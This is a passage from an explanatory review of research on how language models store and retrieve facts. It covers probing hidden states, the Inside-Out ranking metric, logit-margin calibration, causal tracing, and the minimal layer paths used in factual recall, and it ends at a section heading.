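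Li's first version, which subtracted points for wrong answers, estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that the code raised every negative score for a difficulty level to zero, although the paper said it did not. This favoured small models, which guess more often. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. They have little confidence in that number either, and take the size of the change as evidence that the method is unreliable. Li conceded in his reply that the method "cannot reliably estimate" the size of closed models. His revised version no longer penalises wrong answers, drops the ambiguous questions and gives ranges, but its central estimate for GPT-5.5 is still three times that of his critics. The ranges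 reflect how well the line fits the open models, and do not include the uncertainty about how to score the answers.

Li's result on progress over time is more robust. On reasoning benchmarks, newer models do far better than older ones of the same size. Li calculates that if the same were true of rare facts, scores at a given size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. He found a rise of 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Sturb and LawrenceC checked the corresponding result in the first version, for example by allowing for differences between developers, and it remained each time. This would be expected if parameters can hold only a limited number of bits, though it does not establish that limit.

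### Tracing answers back to the training text

A model's size does not determine which facts it can recall. Li found that for the best-known institutions and places in his test, models correctly answered about 73% of questions about names but only 47% of those about founding or opening years. For the most obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. He suggests that accuracy depends on how often the particular fact appears in the training text. Thousands of documents may name a famous bridge, but few of them give the year it opened.

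Li could not check this directly, because he did not have the models' training text. LUMOS, the method behind the OLMo 2 results in the previous section, starts from the training text. Ye and colleagues sampled web pages, Wikipedia articles and academic papers from it, picked out the entities in them and counted how often each name occurs in the full text. Another language model then wrote multiple-choice questions based on the sampled passages. The model being tested was trained on these passages, so a wrong answer can't be explained by the relevant passage being missing from the training text, as a wrong answer about an event after training could.

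The smallest OLMo 2 model correctly answered 87% of questions about frequent entities and 54% of questions about entities that occur only once, while the largest correctly answered 92% and 68%. Some of these answers must be guesses, since the models also chose the right option for about 33% to 44% of questions about later events that they could not answer unaided. If questions about rare entities are equally easy to guess, correcting for guessing suggests that the smallest model knew about 31% of these facts and the largest about 43%.

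Even so, this is more than the biography experiment might suggest for a single mention. The answer options may partly explain this, since a model only has to recognise the answer. OLMo 2 has also read varied texts about many other entities, which helped in the biography experiment too.

Ye and colleagues argue that the models store many more rare facts than they can express. Their main evidence compares two different measures. On facts about entities mentioned once, a probe scored 84%, while the smallest model answered 54% correctly. The 84% is the average score the probe gave to correct answers, so a probe that gave every answer 0.84, right or wrong, would also score 84%. The probe's score also does not reliably track what the model has read. Without the filter that removed questions the models could answer unaided, the smallest model's probe score was 81% on one set of questions about later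 events and 42% on another.

The same filter exaggerates the difference in accuracy between seen and unseen material. Without it, the largest model's score on questions about current events rises from 44% to 61%, compared with 80% on questions from web text. Some of the questions that the filter removed probably had answers the model could already have known.

LUMOS also has the limits of any search for exact names. A search for "Scarlett Johansson" misses a page that refers to her only as "the star of Lost in Translation", and may count pages about someone else with the same name. For frequent entities, the count does not show how many pages state the fact in question. Finding a passage in the training text also does not prove that the model's answer came from it. To establish that, researchers would have to retrain the model without the passage and see whether the answer changed. Counterfactual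 memorisation is based on this comparison.

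## Reading knowledge from hidden states when the answer does not show it

A model that answers a question wrongly may still store the fact. To check, researchers train a probe to predict from the model's hidden states whether a proposed answer is correct. If the probe separates right answers from wrong ones better than the model's own output does, the model may store knowledge that it does not express. The strength of this evidence depends on how the researchers built the probe and what they compared it with.

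### Building a probe

The researcher adds a candidate answer to a question, for example "In what year was Scarlett Johansson born? 1984", runs the model on the text and saves the hidden state at one token position after one layer. They do the same with a wrong answer, such as "1986", and repeat this for a few thousand questions. The usual probe is a logistic regression:

p(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

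Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights and b is a single number. The researcher fits w and b on training data, then tests the probe on facts that were not in that data.

The wrong answers have to be plausible. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) criticises an earlier dataset for statements such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". A model would almost never write this, so a probe could do well just by detecting unlikely text. Researchers can avoid this by sampling the wrong answers from the model itself, but then most of the right answers will come from questions the model tends to get right and most of the wrong ones from questions it tends to get wrong. The probe may therefore learn to recognise which questions the model tends to get right. To prevent this, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, train their probe only on questions the model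 normally answers correctly. They pair each right answer with a wrong one that the model gave to the same question.

Researchers usually report a probe's performance as an AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms at every threshold. The AUC equals the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 when every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

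A probe's AUC can depend heavily on which token the probe reads. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, probed Mistral-7B-Instruct as it answered trivia questions in free text. The probe reached an AUC of 0.71 at the last token of the whole response and 0.85 at the last token of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about Connecticut. Their best AUC from the model's output alone was 0.75. Probes usually worked best on middle to later layers.

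### Controls

A probe can learn its task from the training labels, even if the hidden states contain little about the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with random labels. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They then assigned each word a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained the probes again. A probe can only learn these labels by memorising them. The difference between the two accuracies is called selectivity:

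selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more complex probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The complex probe did about as well on the real labels but was much better at memorising random ones, which is a reason to prefer linear probes.

Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply this control to properties of whole sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it by shuffling the real labels among hidden states at the same position, so that a probe cannot beat the control just by learning which positions have high success rates. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 AUC in one model and 0.26 in another. In a test of facts, a researcher could similarly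 shuffle the labels among the candidate answers to each question.

Researchers also need a baseline that uses only the text and other visible output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, asked models for identifiers from cybersecurity catalogues and trained classifiers to detect invented ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, a classifier given only the identifiers the model had written reached an AUC of 0.98, so a probe with a similar score might only have learned to recognise the identifiers. The full baseline also used the prompt, the model's output probabilities and its agreement across repeated answers. Adding hidden states to this baseline raised the AUC by about 0.004 for the identifiers and about 0.039 for multiple-choice questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) likewise found that hidden states predicted correctness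 at most about three percentage points better than the prompt text.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used a probe on one model's hidden states, recorded as it read a question, to predict whether a different model would answer that question correctly. This generally worked about as well as a probe on the answering model's own states, partly because the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. On the questions where they disagreed, a model's own states gave an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. For facts, the states therefore seem to contain information specific to the model as well as information about the question's general difficulty.

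The test should also include relations absent from the probe's training data. A probe trained and tested on record labels may learn which labels are most often correct, without learning anything about the musicians. Failure on a held-out relation is harder to interpret, because Orgad and colleagues found that probes transfer only between tasks that require similar skills.

Finally, the researcher must choose the layer without looking at the test results. If a model has 32 layers and each has its own probe, the best of the 32 test scores will be partly luck. Gekhman and colleagues chose the layer using a separate set of about 200 questions, while Li and colleagues decided in advance to use the layer 70% of the way up the model.

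Even a probe that passes all these controls cannot show that the model uses the information, which takes an intervention such as ablation.

### Ranking correct answers above incorrect ones

*Inside-Out* defines knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above plausible incorrect ones. Suppose a scoring method S gives every candidate answer to a question q a number. Then

K(q; S) = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

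If K is 1, the model has perfect knowledge of the fact according to that scoring method. K is much like an AUC calculated for each question. The full definition averages K over different wordings, but the study used only one wording per question to limit computation.

Gekhman and colleagues compare three external scoring methods, which use only the model's output probabilities, with an internal one:

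- P(a | q) is the probability that the model writes answer a to question q.
- The length-normalised version takes the nth root of this probability for an answer of n tokens, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage.
- P(True) comes from showing the model the question with a proposed answer and asking it to reply "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect. The score is the probability of "A".
- The internal score is the output of a linear probe on the hidden state for the question and answer.

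They call knowledge hidden if the internal method's average K exceeds that of every external method by more than chance would explain.

The study tested versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B trained to follow instructions. It used about 1,700 questions on four relations: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from each model, added the one it gives by default, and added the correct answer from the dataset if it was missing. Another language model judged which answers were correct.

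The table shows Gemma's scores for the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

| Candidate | Correct? | P(a given q) | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
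| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, and only the probe ranks all eight correctly. It gives even "Volvo Buses" a probability below 0.5, so it would reject every candidate if it judged them one at a time, but K doesn't capture this because it measures only the order of the scores.

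The probe had a higher average K than every external method for all three models and all four relations. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best external method, which was always P(True). This is a relative difference, such as an increase from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap averaged 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers then added the correct answer to the list, and for 9% of the questions the probe ranked it above every incorrect answer, although the model had never produced it. The share fell to 7.2% when they counted only questions where the model gave the added answer a probability below 1%.

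These cases show that a model can recognise an answer it practically never writes, but they may not show that it stores the fact in the direction of the question. When the researchers give the model a spouse's name, it can start from that name and may use a link it learned only in the reverse direction. Gekhman and colleagues describe the results as perfect knowledge that the model fails to generate. This is true under their definition, but it would be misleading if the model had learned only the reverse fact.

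Choosing the candidate with the highest probe score raised accuracy modestly, from 21.2% for the models' default answers to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

### A model that answered YES to everything

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most supposedly hidden knowledge is already visible in a model's output scores. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did, and the other half had one change so that they didn't. The model answered YES to all of them, so it was right 50% of the time. A linear probe on its hidden states separated the two halves with an AUC of 0.96.

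The researchers then looked at the scores, or logits, that the output layer gives to the two possible answers:

margin = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

If the model has to choose between the two words, it answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. The margin was above zero for every item, and its average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model would always answer YES. But the margin was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUC of 0.89. The model's output therefore contained most of the information that the probe found, even though its answers didn't show it.

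Villuri and colleagues corrected this by fitting a single new threshold, about 2.93, and counting the answer as YES only if the margin was above it. This raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. They fitted the threshold on 29 of the 30 logical structures in the data and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, because it moved the average margin close to zero while largely preserving the order of the items.

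When a model's answers carry no information, comparing the margin with a probe distinguishes three cases:

| Case | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | High | High | A better threshold |
| Concealment | Near 0.5 | High | Access to the hidden states |
| Absence | Low | Low | Nothing that a linear probe can find |

Qwen3-0.6B showed mostly miscalibration. It also showed some concealment, since the probe's AUC was still 0.076 higher than the margin's. This difference was only 0.010 in the 4-billion-parameter version and 0.008 in the 8-billion-parameter version.

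The example of absent knowledge was a task in which an ant moves around a grid and the model judges a statement about the ant's final position. With four to six moves, the margin reached an AUC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58. With two or three moves, the margin reached 0.59 and the probe 0.70, so the hidden states contained some information that the output did not.

The controls for the logic task were unusually thorough. The researchers chose the probe's layer using only the training structures, and a text encoder with no access to the model reached an AUC of only 0.64. But a probe that saw the model's hidden states for the conclusion without the premises reached 0.82, because some invalid conclusions, especially negated ones, sounded less plausible. When a conclusion was made invalid only by swapping the roles of two things in it, the probe without the premises fell to 0.59, while the one with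 them reached 0.92. The hidden states therefore contain the result of some checking, but the headline figure of 0.96 overstates how much.

### How much of this applies to stored facts

A misplaced threshold cannot explain the gap in *Inside-Out*. K depends only on the order of candidate answers to the same question, and adding the same number to every score leaves that order unchanged. *Inside-Out* also already includes a form of the margin. Gekhman and colleagues calculate P(True) from the logits for "A" and "B" alone, so

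P(True) = 1 / (1 + e^−(logit(A) − logit(B)))

This rises whenever the margin between the two letters rises, so both rank answers in the same order, apart from possible ties due to rounding. The probe still did better for every model and relation.

The threshold does matter for studies that score yes-or-no judgements about facts. Ye and colleagues asked the OLMo 2 models whether their own answers were correct. The smallest model judged its answers correctly for 28% of questions from academic papers in its training text and 66% of questions about later events. Its answers were right 76% and 33% of the time, so it would have scored 24% and 67% by rejecting every answer. The largest model scored 84% and 53%, and would have scored 83% and 44% by accepting every answer. Much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar questions could therefore come from a general tendency to say no or yes,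 although Ye and colleagues conclude that self-assessment is reliable on trained content and collapses on unseen content.

The use of letters in P(True) may also be a weakness. When Villuri and colleagues replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the AUC of the 4-billion-parameter model's margin fell to 0.03 in one version of the prompt, which means the margin still separated the items almost perfectly but in the wrong direction. An effect this extreme can't have occurred throughout *Inside-Out*, because P(True) was the best external method there, but a weaker confusion over the letters would make the models' output look less informative than it is. Asking for YES or NO might therefore narrow the 40% gap.

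Villuri and colleagues also examined models that wrote their own conclusions, which is closer to how most studies of hidden knowledge work. Ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.95 in the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.82 for the hidden states. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. This is less of a problem in *Inside-Out*, which compares answers to the same question. Those answers are mostly short names, so completeness and question difficulty should matter little. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) supports this kind of comparison. Across questions, hidden states predicted correctness no better than a language model fine-tuned to read the visible text, but they still carried a signal about which of two answers to the same question was correct.

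Gekhman and colleagues report neither a text-only baseline nor a random-label control. In the probe's training data, the correct answers all matched the dataset's wording, while the incorrect ones came from sampling at a high temperature, which makes unusual output more likely. The probe could therefore have learned partly to prefer names that look like database entries, which would help it pick out the correct answers that the researchers added to the lists.

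The probe's training and test questions also covered the same four relations. Overlapping questions were removed, but the same manufacturer or record label could still be the answer to several questions, so the probe could learn which answers are common. This can't easily explain the results for spouses, since few people are the answer to more than one spouse question.

The two studies differ most in what the model has to do. In the logic task, the prompt contains the premises, so the hidden states can hold a result the model worked out from them, whereas in *Inside-Out* the model must recall facts stored in its parameters. Ashuach and colleagues found that a model's own states have an advantage for facts but not for mathematics, which is a reason not to assume that the two tasks behave alike. Villuri and colleagues did not test factual recall, so their claim that most hidden knowledge is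 already in the logits goes beyond their evidence.

Li and colleagues come closer to testing that claim, since their security-identifier task requires recall and their baseline includes the model's output scores. Hidden states added very little to that baseline, but it was already nearly perfect, and the comparison was across questions. To settle the question for *Inside-Out*, researchers would have to repeat its experiment with a YES–NO margin, a text-only classifier and a probe tested on a relation it was not trained on. If the probe still ranked answers better than both the margin and the classifier, the case for hidden factual knowledge would be much stronger.

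## Tracing how a stored fact is retrieved

Researchers test which hidden states and components a model uses to recall a fact by changing them and measuring the effect on the output, because probes cannot show this. They use facts the model already recalls correctly and try to trace the steps from the name in the prompt to the answer.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that needs only one prompt. Applied to "Scarlett Johansson was born in the year", it takes three runs:

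1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The researcher saves every hidden state and notes the probability of "1984".
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "Scarlett Johansson" before they enter the first layer. The model loses much of the information about who the sentence describes, and the probability of "1984" falls.
3. In the restored run, the researcher adds noise again but replaces one hidden state with its saved clean version, for example the one at "Johansson" after layer 15. The rest of the computation continues without interference.

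The probability of the correct answer in each run gives two quantities:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

In an invented example, the probability of "1984" is 0.62 in the clean run, 0.04 in the corrupted run and 0.33 in the restored run. The total effect is 0.58 and the indirect effect of the restored state is 0.29, so restoring this one state recovers half of the probability lost to the noise. If restoring the state at "born" after the same layer raises the probability only to 0.06, its indirect effect is 0.02. Repeating the restored run for every position and layer shows which states matter most.

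Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) completes correctly. Noise reduced the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single hidden state had a large effect in two places. One was the last token of the prompt in the final layers, as expected, since the model makes its prediction there. The other was the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers, where restoring the state after layer 15 raised the probability by an average of 8.7 percentage points.

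The researchers then restored the contributions of MLPs and attention separately. At the last token of the name, the MLPs had an indirect effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When the researchers restored a hidden state at this token but held the MLPs there at their corrupted values, states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. A clean state in a low layer therefore helps mainly because later MLPs process it. From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and add stored properties of it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

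The last token of the name is not always the most important one. For the maker of Windows Media Player, the important token was "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it was "Mitsubishi". For some other facts, no part of the name stood out, which cannot be seen from the average.

### How the settings change the trace

Meng and colleagues used noise with three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors, and repeated each run with ten noise samples. With noise of only one standard deviation, the total effect was so small that they could hardly measure how much any single state recovered. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still get the right answer.

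Strong noise has its own problem, because it produces inputs unlike any in the model's training. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested this on a small GPT-2 model with sentences to complete, such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain attention heads normally put 58% of their attention on the correct name, "Mary". When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John", these heads split their attention 26% to 21% between the two names. When they replaced that "John" with "Mary", the heads worked as usual and favoured "John", which was now the correct answer. Noise may therefore disrupt the mechanism as well as remove the information.

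Instead of adding noise, researchers can replace the subject of a factual prompt with a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 145 pairs of prompts with GPT-2 XL. Noise produced a clear peak in the MLPs around layer 16, but this peak hardly stood out when they replaced the subject. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on the settings. In some arithmetic tasks, however, replacement gave the sharper peak, so they do not conclude that the results with noise are illusory.

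The results also depend on how many layers are restored at once. Restoring the contribution of a single MLP usually had a negligible effect, so Meng and colleagues restored a window of ten neighbouring layers. Their peak for MLPs, plotted at layer 17, is the effect of restoring layers 13 to 22 together. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring several layers together with the sum of the effects of restoring each one alone. With windows of three, five and ten layers, the joint peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum, so the peak cannot be assigned to one layer. The joint effect may be larger because a wide window prevents corrupted information from re-entering between the restored layers, or because the layers together perform a step that none can perform alone.

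Even the importance of the last token of the name depends partly on how researchers measure the effect. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects over all layers and compared this token with those in the middle of the name. When they replaced the name, the last token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle tokens on the probability of the correct answer, but only 1.22 times their effect on the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect answers. When they added noise to the name instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had more effect than the last on the logit difference.

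A trace also reveals only how the model processes what differs between the two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, "The Colosseum is in", replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre shows how the model handles the landmark, while translating the prompt into Italian shows how it represents the language. If a researcher changes "Angela Merkel is the leader of" to "Joe Biden is the leader of", the trace will miss any component that only determines that the answer should be a country, because both prompts require one.

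### Restoring an answer and breaking it

Causal tracing puts clean information into a corrupted run to test whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer. A researcher can also put corrupted information into a clean run to test whether the component is necessary for the answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain the difference between restoring a component and corrupting it. Suppose a component C produces the answer only if it receives the right signals from both A and B, like an AND gate. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run has no effect, since B is still corrupted, but corrupting A in a clean run prevents the answer. If either signal is enough, as in an OR gate, restoring A brings the answer back, but corrupting A changes nothing because B still works.

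Causal tracing can therefore miss components that work only in combination, and it can't show that a component it finds is necessary. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, accordingly claims only that a component is sufficient "in the target context". A restored state may also just pass on a birth year that an earlier layer supplied.

### From the name to the answer in three stages

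Causal tracing finds states from which the answer can be recovered, but does not show how information moves between tokens. Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). They prevented the last token of the prompt from attending to chosen earlier tokens in several neighbouring layers, then measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Only attention moves information between positions, so a large fall means that the answer depended on information the last token received from those tokens in those layers.

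They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, each on about 1,200 prompts it had completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They blocked nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. The results suggest that the models retrieve a fact in three stages.

First, attributes of the subject accumulate at the last token of its name. Geva and colleagues applied the output layer to the hidden state at this token and measured what share of the 50 most likely words came from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". When the researchers switched off ten consecutive MLPs early in GPT-2, the share fell by about 88%, compared with less than 30% when they switched off attention. To confirm that the information collects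 at the last token, they blocked all but one token of the name. The probability of the answer typically fell by 50% to 100% when the last token was blocked, but usually changed little when it was the one left unblocked.

This measure counts words related to the subject, but not all of them reflect facts about it. The list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, contains "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The measure is evidence that the model gathers associations at the name, but weaker evidence that it has retrieved particular facts there.

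In the second stage, the relation reaches the last token. Blocking attention to the words outside the name, such as "is owned by", reduced the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. This effect peaked in lower layers than the effect of blocking attention to the name. Blocking a single layer in GPT-2 made no significant difference, so the model may transfer the relation over several layers.

In the third stage, attention extracts the answer from the name. Blocking attention to the name in the middle and upper layers reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%. Geva and colleagues also converted the attention contribution at the last token into a ranking of words and checked whether the model's final answer came first. It did in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2. Blocking the name lowered this rate to 30.2%, and blocking everything else lowered it to 31.5%. In the hidden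 state at the name, the correct word ranked only about 1,000th on average, so attention did more than copy a finished answer.

In 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, the researchers found an attention head whose parameters appeared to contain the link from the subject to the answer, such as from "iPod" to "Apple". Facts may therefore be stored in attention parameters as well as in MLPs.

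Some of the effect of blocking is unrelated to facts, because GPT-type models depend heavily on the first token of a prompt, whatever it is. When Geva and colleagues left that token unblocked, blocking the name reduced the probability by at most 40%, though the order of the stages stayed the same. Information may also have moved between tokens before the blocked layers, which is one reason they blocked several layers at once.

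Their GPT-2 prompts also appear to be the ones in which Saynova and colleagues later found many probable guesses. If so, the averages mix recall with guessing, and it isn't clear that both follow the same three stages.

The roles of MLPs and attention may also differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs are important in GPT-type models, but finds that models based on Alibaba's Qwen rely more on attention.

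### Partial signals that add up

In the three-stage account, the relation acts as a query that selects one attribute of the subject. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found a less selective process in Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. Several components each make a set of words more likely, and the model outputs the correct answer because it belongs to more than one of these sets.

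The researchers estimated which words each component makes more likely by applying the output layer to that component's contribution to the residual stream. They also split each attention head's contribution into the part that came from the subject and the part from the relation.

For "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads mostly use the subject and raise words associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others mostly use the relation and raise many countries about equally, whichever landmark the prompt names. Mixed heads do both, and the MLPs also raise many words that fit the relation. With invented contributions to the logits, the sum might look like this:

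| Source | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Relation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Combining the subject and the relation gives Italy the highest score, because the subject alone cannot separate it from Rome and the relation alone cannot separate it from Spain. This also explains why wrong answers like Rome and Spain often rank near the top. Some heads that use the subject raise a word's score even when the word doesn't fit the question. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of these heads still clearly favoured "basketball".

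Chughtai and colleagues wrote their prompts by hand and counted a fact as correct if the answer was among the model's ten most likely words, so the model may not have fully recalled the fact in some cases. They found similar mechanisms in other models, although the attention heads that use the relation seemed to depend more on the subject in larger models.

If a model produces an answer by adding contributions from several components, intervening on one component will often change the answer's probability without determining the answer. For example, restoring the contribution from the subject might make "Italy" much more likely, but this does not mean that the component could have produced the answer alone. The contribution from the relation could also produce a plausible country for a landmark the model has never read about, so some components used for recall may also produce guesses.

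### The smallest set of layers that still gives the answer

Restoring one state at a time shows where the answer can be recovered, but not which layers the model needed to retrieve it. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a name before the model can answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers) on 2,000 correctly completed prompts each.

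The main example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". The researchers first find the layer after which the name needs no further processing. They do this by copying the hidden states at "Angela Merkel" after a given layer into every higher layer, which they call locking. If they lock the name too early, the model outputs something generic, such as "The". Layer 9 is the earliest at which they can lock this name and still get "German". The earliest such layer averaged 4.6 for Llama and 8.0 for Qwen over all prompts, although some facts needed 15 or even 20 layers.

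The next operation, isolating, tests whether the model needs all the layers up to that point. The researchers run the model on "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which gives "English", and save the states at "Bill Gates". They then run the Merkel prompt again, but let only a chosen set of layers process her name. The first chosen layer receives the initial vectors for "Angela Merkel", and each later one receives the output of the chosen layer before it. The skipped layers in between receive the saved states for Bill Gates, so any information passed from those states to other tokens points to "English". If the model still answers "German", it doesn't need the skipped layers to process her name.

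Testing every combination would take too long, so Hochman and colleagues use a greedy search, which makes the longest possible jump at each step. In the example, jumping from the initial vectors to layer 5 produces "English", so that jump fails. Jumping to layer 4 produces "German", so layer 4 joins the set. The next jump goes from the output of layer 4 to layer 8. The search ends when it reaches layer 9, or earlier if locking the latest output already gives "German". The researchers call the resulting set a minimal path.

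To look for alternative paths, they repeat the search without this upper limit and allow it to continue to the top of the model. It found a different path for 80.1% of the prompts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These paths were longer and ended much deeper:

| Average per path | Llama, primary | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 4.6 | 13.9 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
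| Steps, including the initial vectors | 5.9 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

The primary path for retrieving a fact usually needed several layers. The evidence for skipped layers varied more between the models than the paper's title suggests. In Qwen, 78.6% of the primary paths skipped at least one layer, but in Llama only 33.1% did.

Hochman and colleagues also joined the beginning of a primary path to the end of an alternative one. At least one such hybrid worked for 35.4% of the prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen. Layers can evidently replace one another in several ways, and sometimes several layers on one path performed the same function as a single layer on the other.

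They then tested how much the model's answer depends on the state at the end of a path. In the table below, "final state" means this state for the original name, and "other name" means the states from the prompt with the replacement name. The figures show how often the model failed to give the correct answer.

| Intervention | Llama, primary | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
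|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other name in all layers above the path | 99.5% | 95.0% | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| Final state above the path, other name below | 44.5% | 76.6% | 56.1% | 76.9% |
| Final state in path layers and above, other name in skipped layers | 34.5% | 48.3% | 53.2% | 64.6% |
| Final state in all layers | 37.0% | 62.0% | 62.7% | 78.7% |

The model nearly always needed the name's state in the layers above the path, but the final state alone was often not enough. Later tokens seem to take information from the name at several depths. In Llama, at least one layer had to pass correct information on to later tokens in 50.1% of the primary paths and 80.6% of the alternative ones, compared with 63.8% and 82.4% in Qwen. In about 15% of all paths, the first layer had to do this, which the researchers had not expected because the model should not yet have retrieved the fact there.

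Retrieval also rarely seemed to depend on a hidden state from which the model could spell out the full name. The researchers tested this with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into another prompt so that the model generates a description of the state's content. Patchscopes recovered the name along only 12.9% of the primary paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen, although it could have missed names stored in another form.

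The states for Bill Gates might have influenced which layers the search selected, so Hochman and colleagues repeated the search, this time filling the skipped layers with the latest state of the original name. The primary paths hardly changed, averaging 5.88 steps instead of 5.91 in Llama and 7.92 instead of 7.97 in Qwen. The alternative paths were also about as long as before, but they ended deeper, at layer 17.7 on average instead of 13.9 in Llama and 20.9 instead of 18.1 in Qwen. The number of steps therefore seems fairly stable, but the depth of the alternative paths depends on the method.

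The experiments by Hochman and colleagues show that retrieving a fact requires several layers, but not that the fact is stored across those layers, as they conclude. By their own account, some of the layers may only prepare the name for retrieval or convert the result into a usable form. The parameters of one layer might therefore hold most of the fact about Merkel, while another layer only combines "Angela" with "Merkel".

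The greedy search can also miss paths because it never reconsiders a jump, so the researchers treat their count of alternative paths as a lower bound. They do not know whether a model uses these paths when nobody interferes with it. A skipped layer may also contribute to the answer in a normal run, even though the model can produce the answer without it.

This redundancy limits what a causal trace can establish. If restoring the state at "Merkel" after a certain layer brings back "German", that state is enough to recover the answer for this prompt, with this corruption and the rest of the model intact. Restoring the state at another layer might work equally well, and switching off the traced layer might change little. Hochman and colleagues suggest that the redundancy could also explain why editing a fact sometimes works best away from the traced location, since an edit may only have to change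 a step in the retrieval.

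## Removing or editing components to test whether they hold a fact

Causal tracing locates information in hidden states, not in parameters. To find the parameters that hold a fact, researchers switch off or rewrite small parts of the model and check which answers change.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

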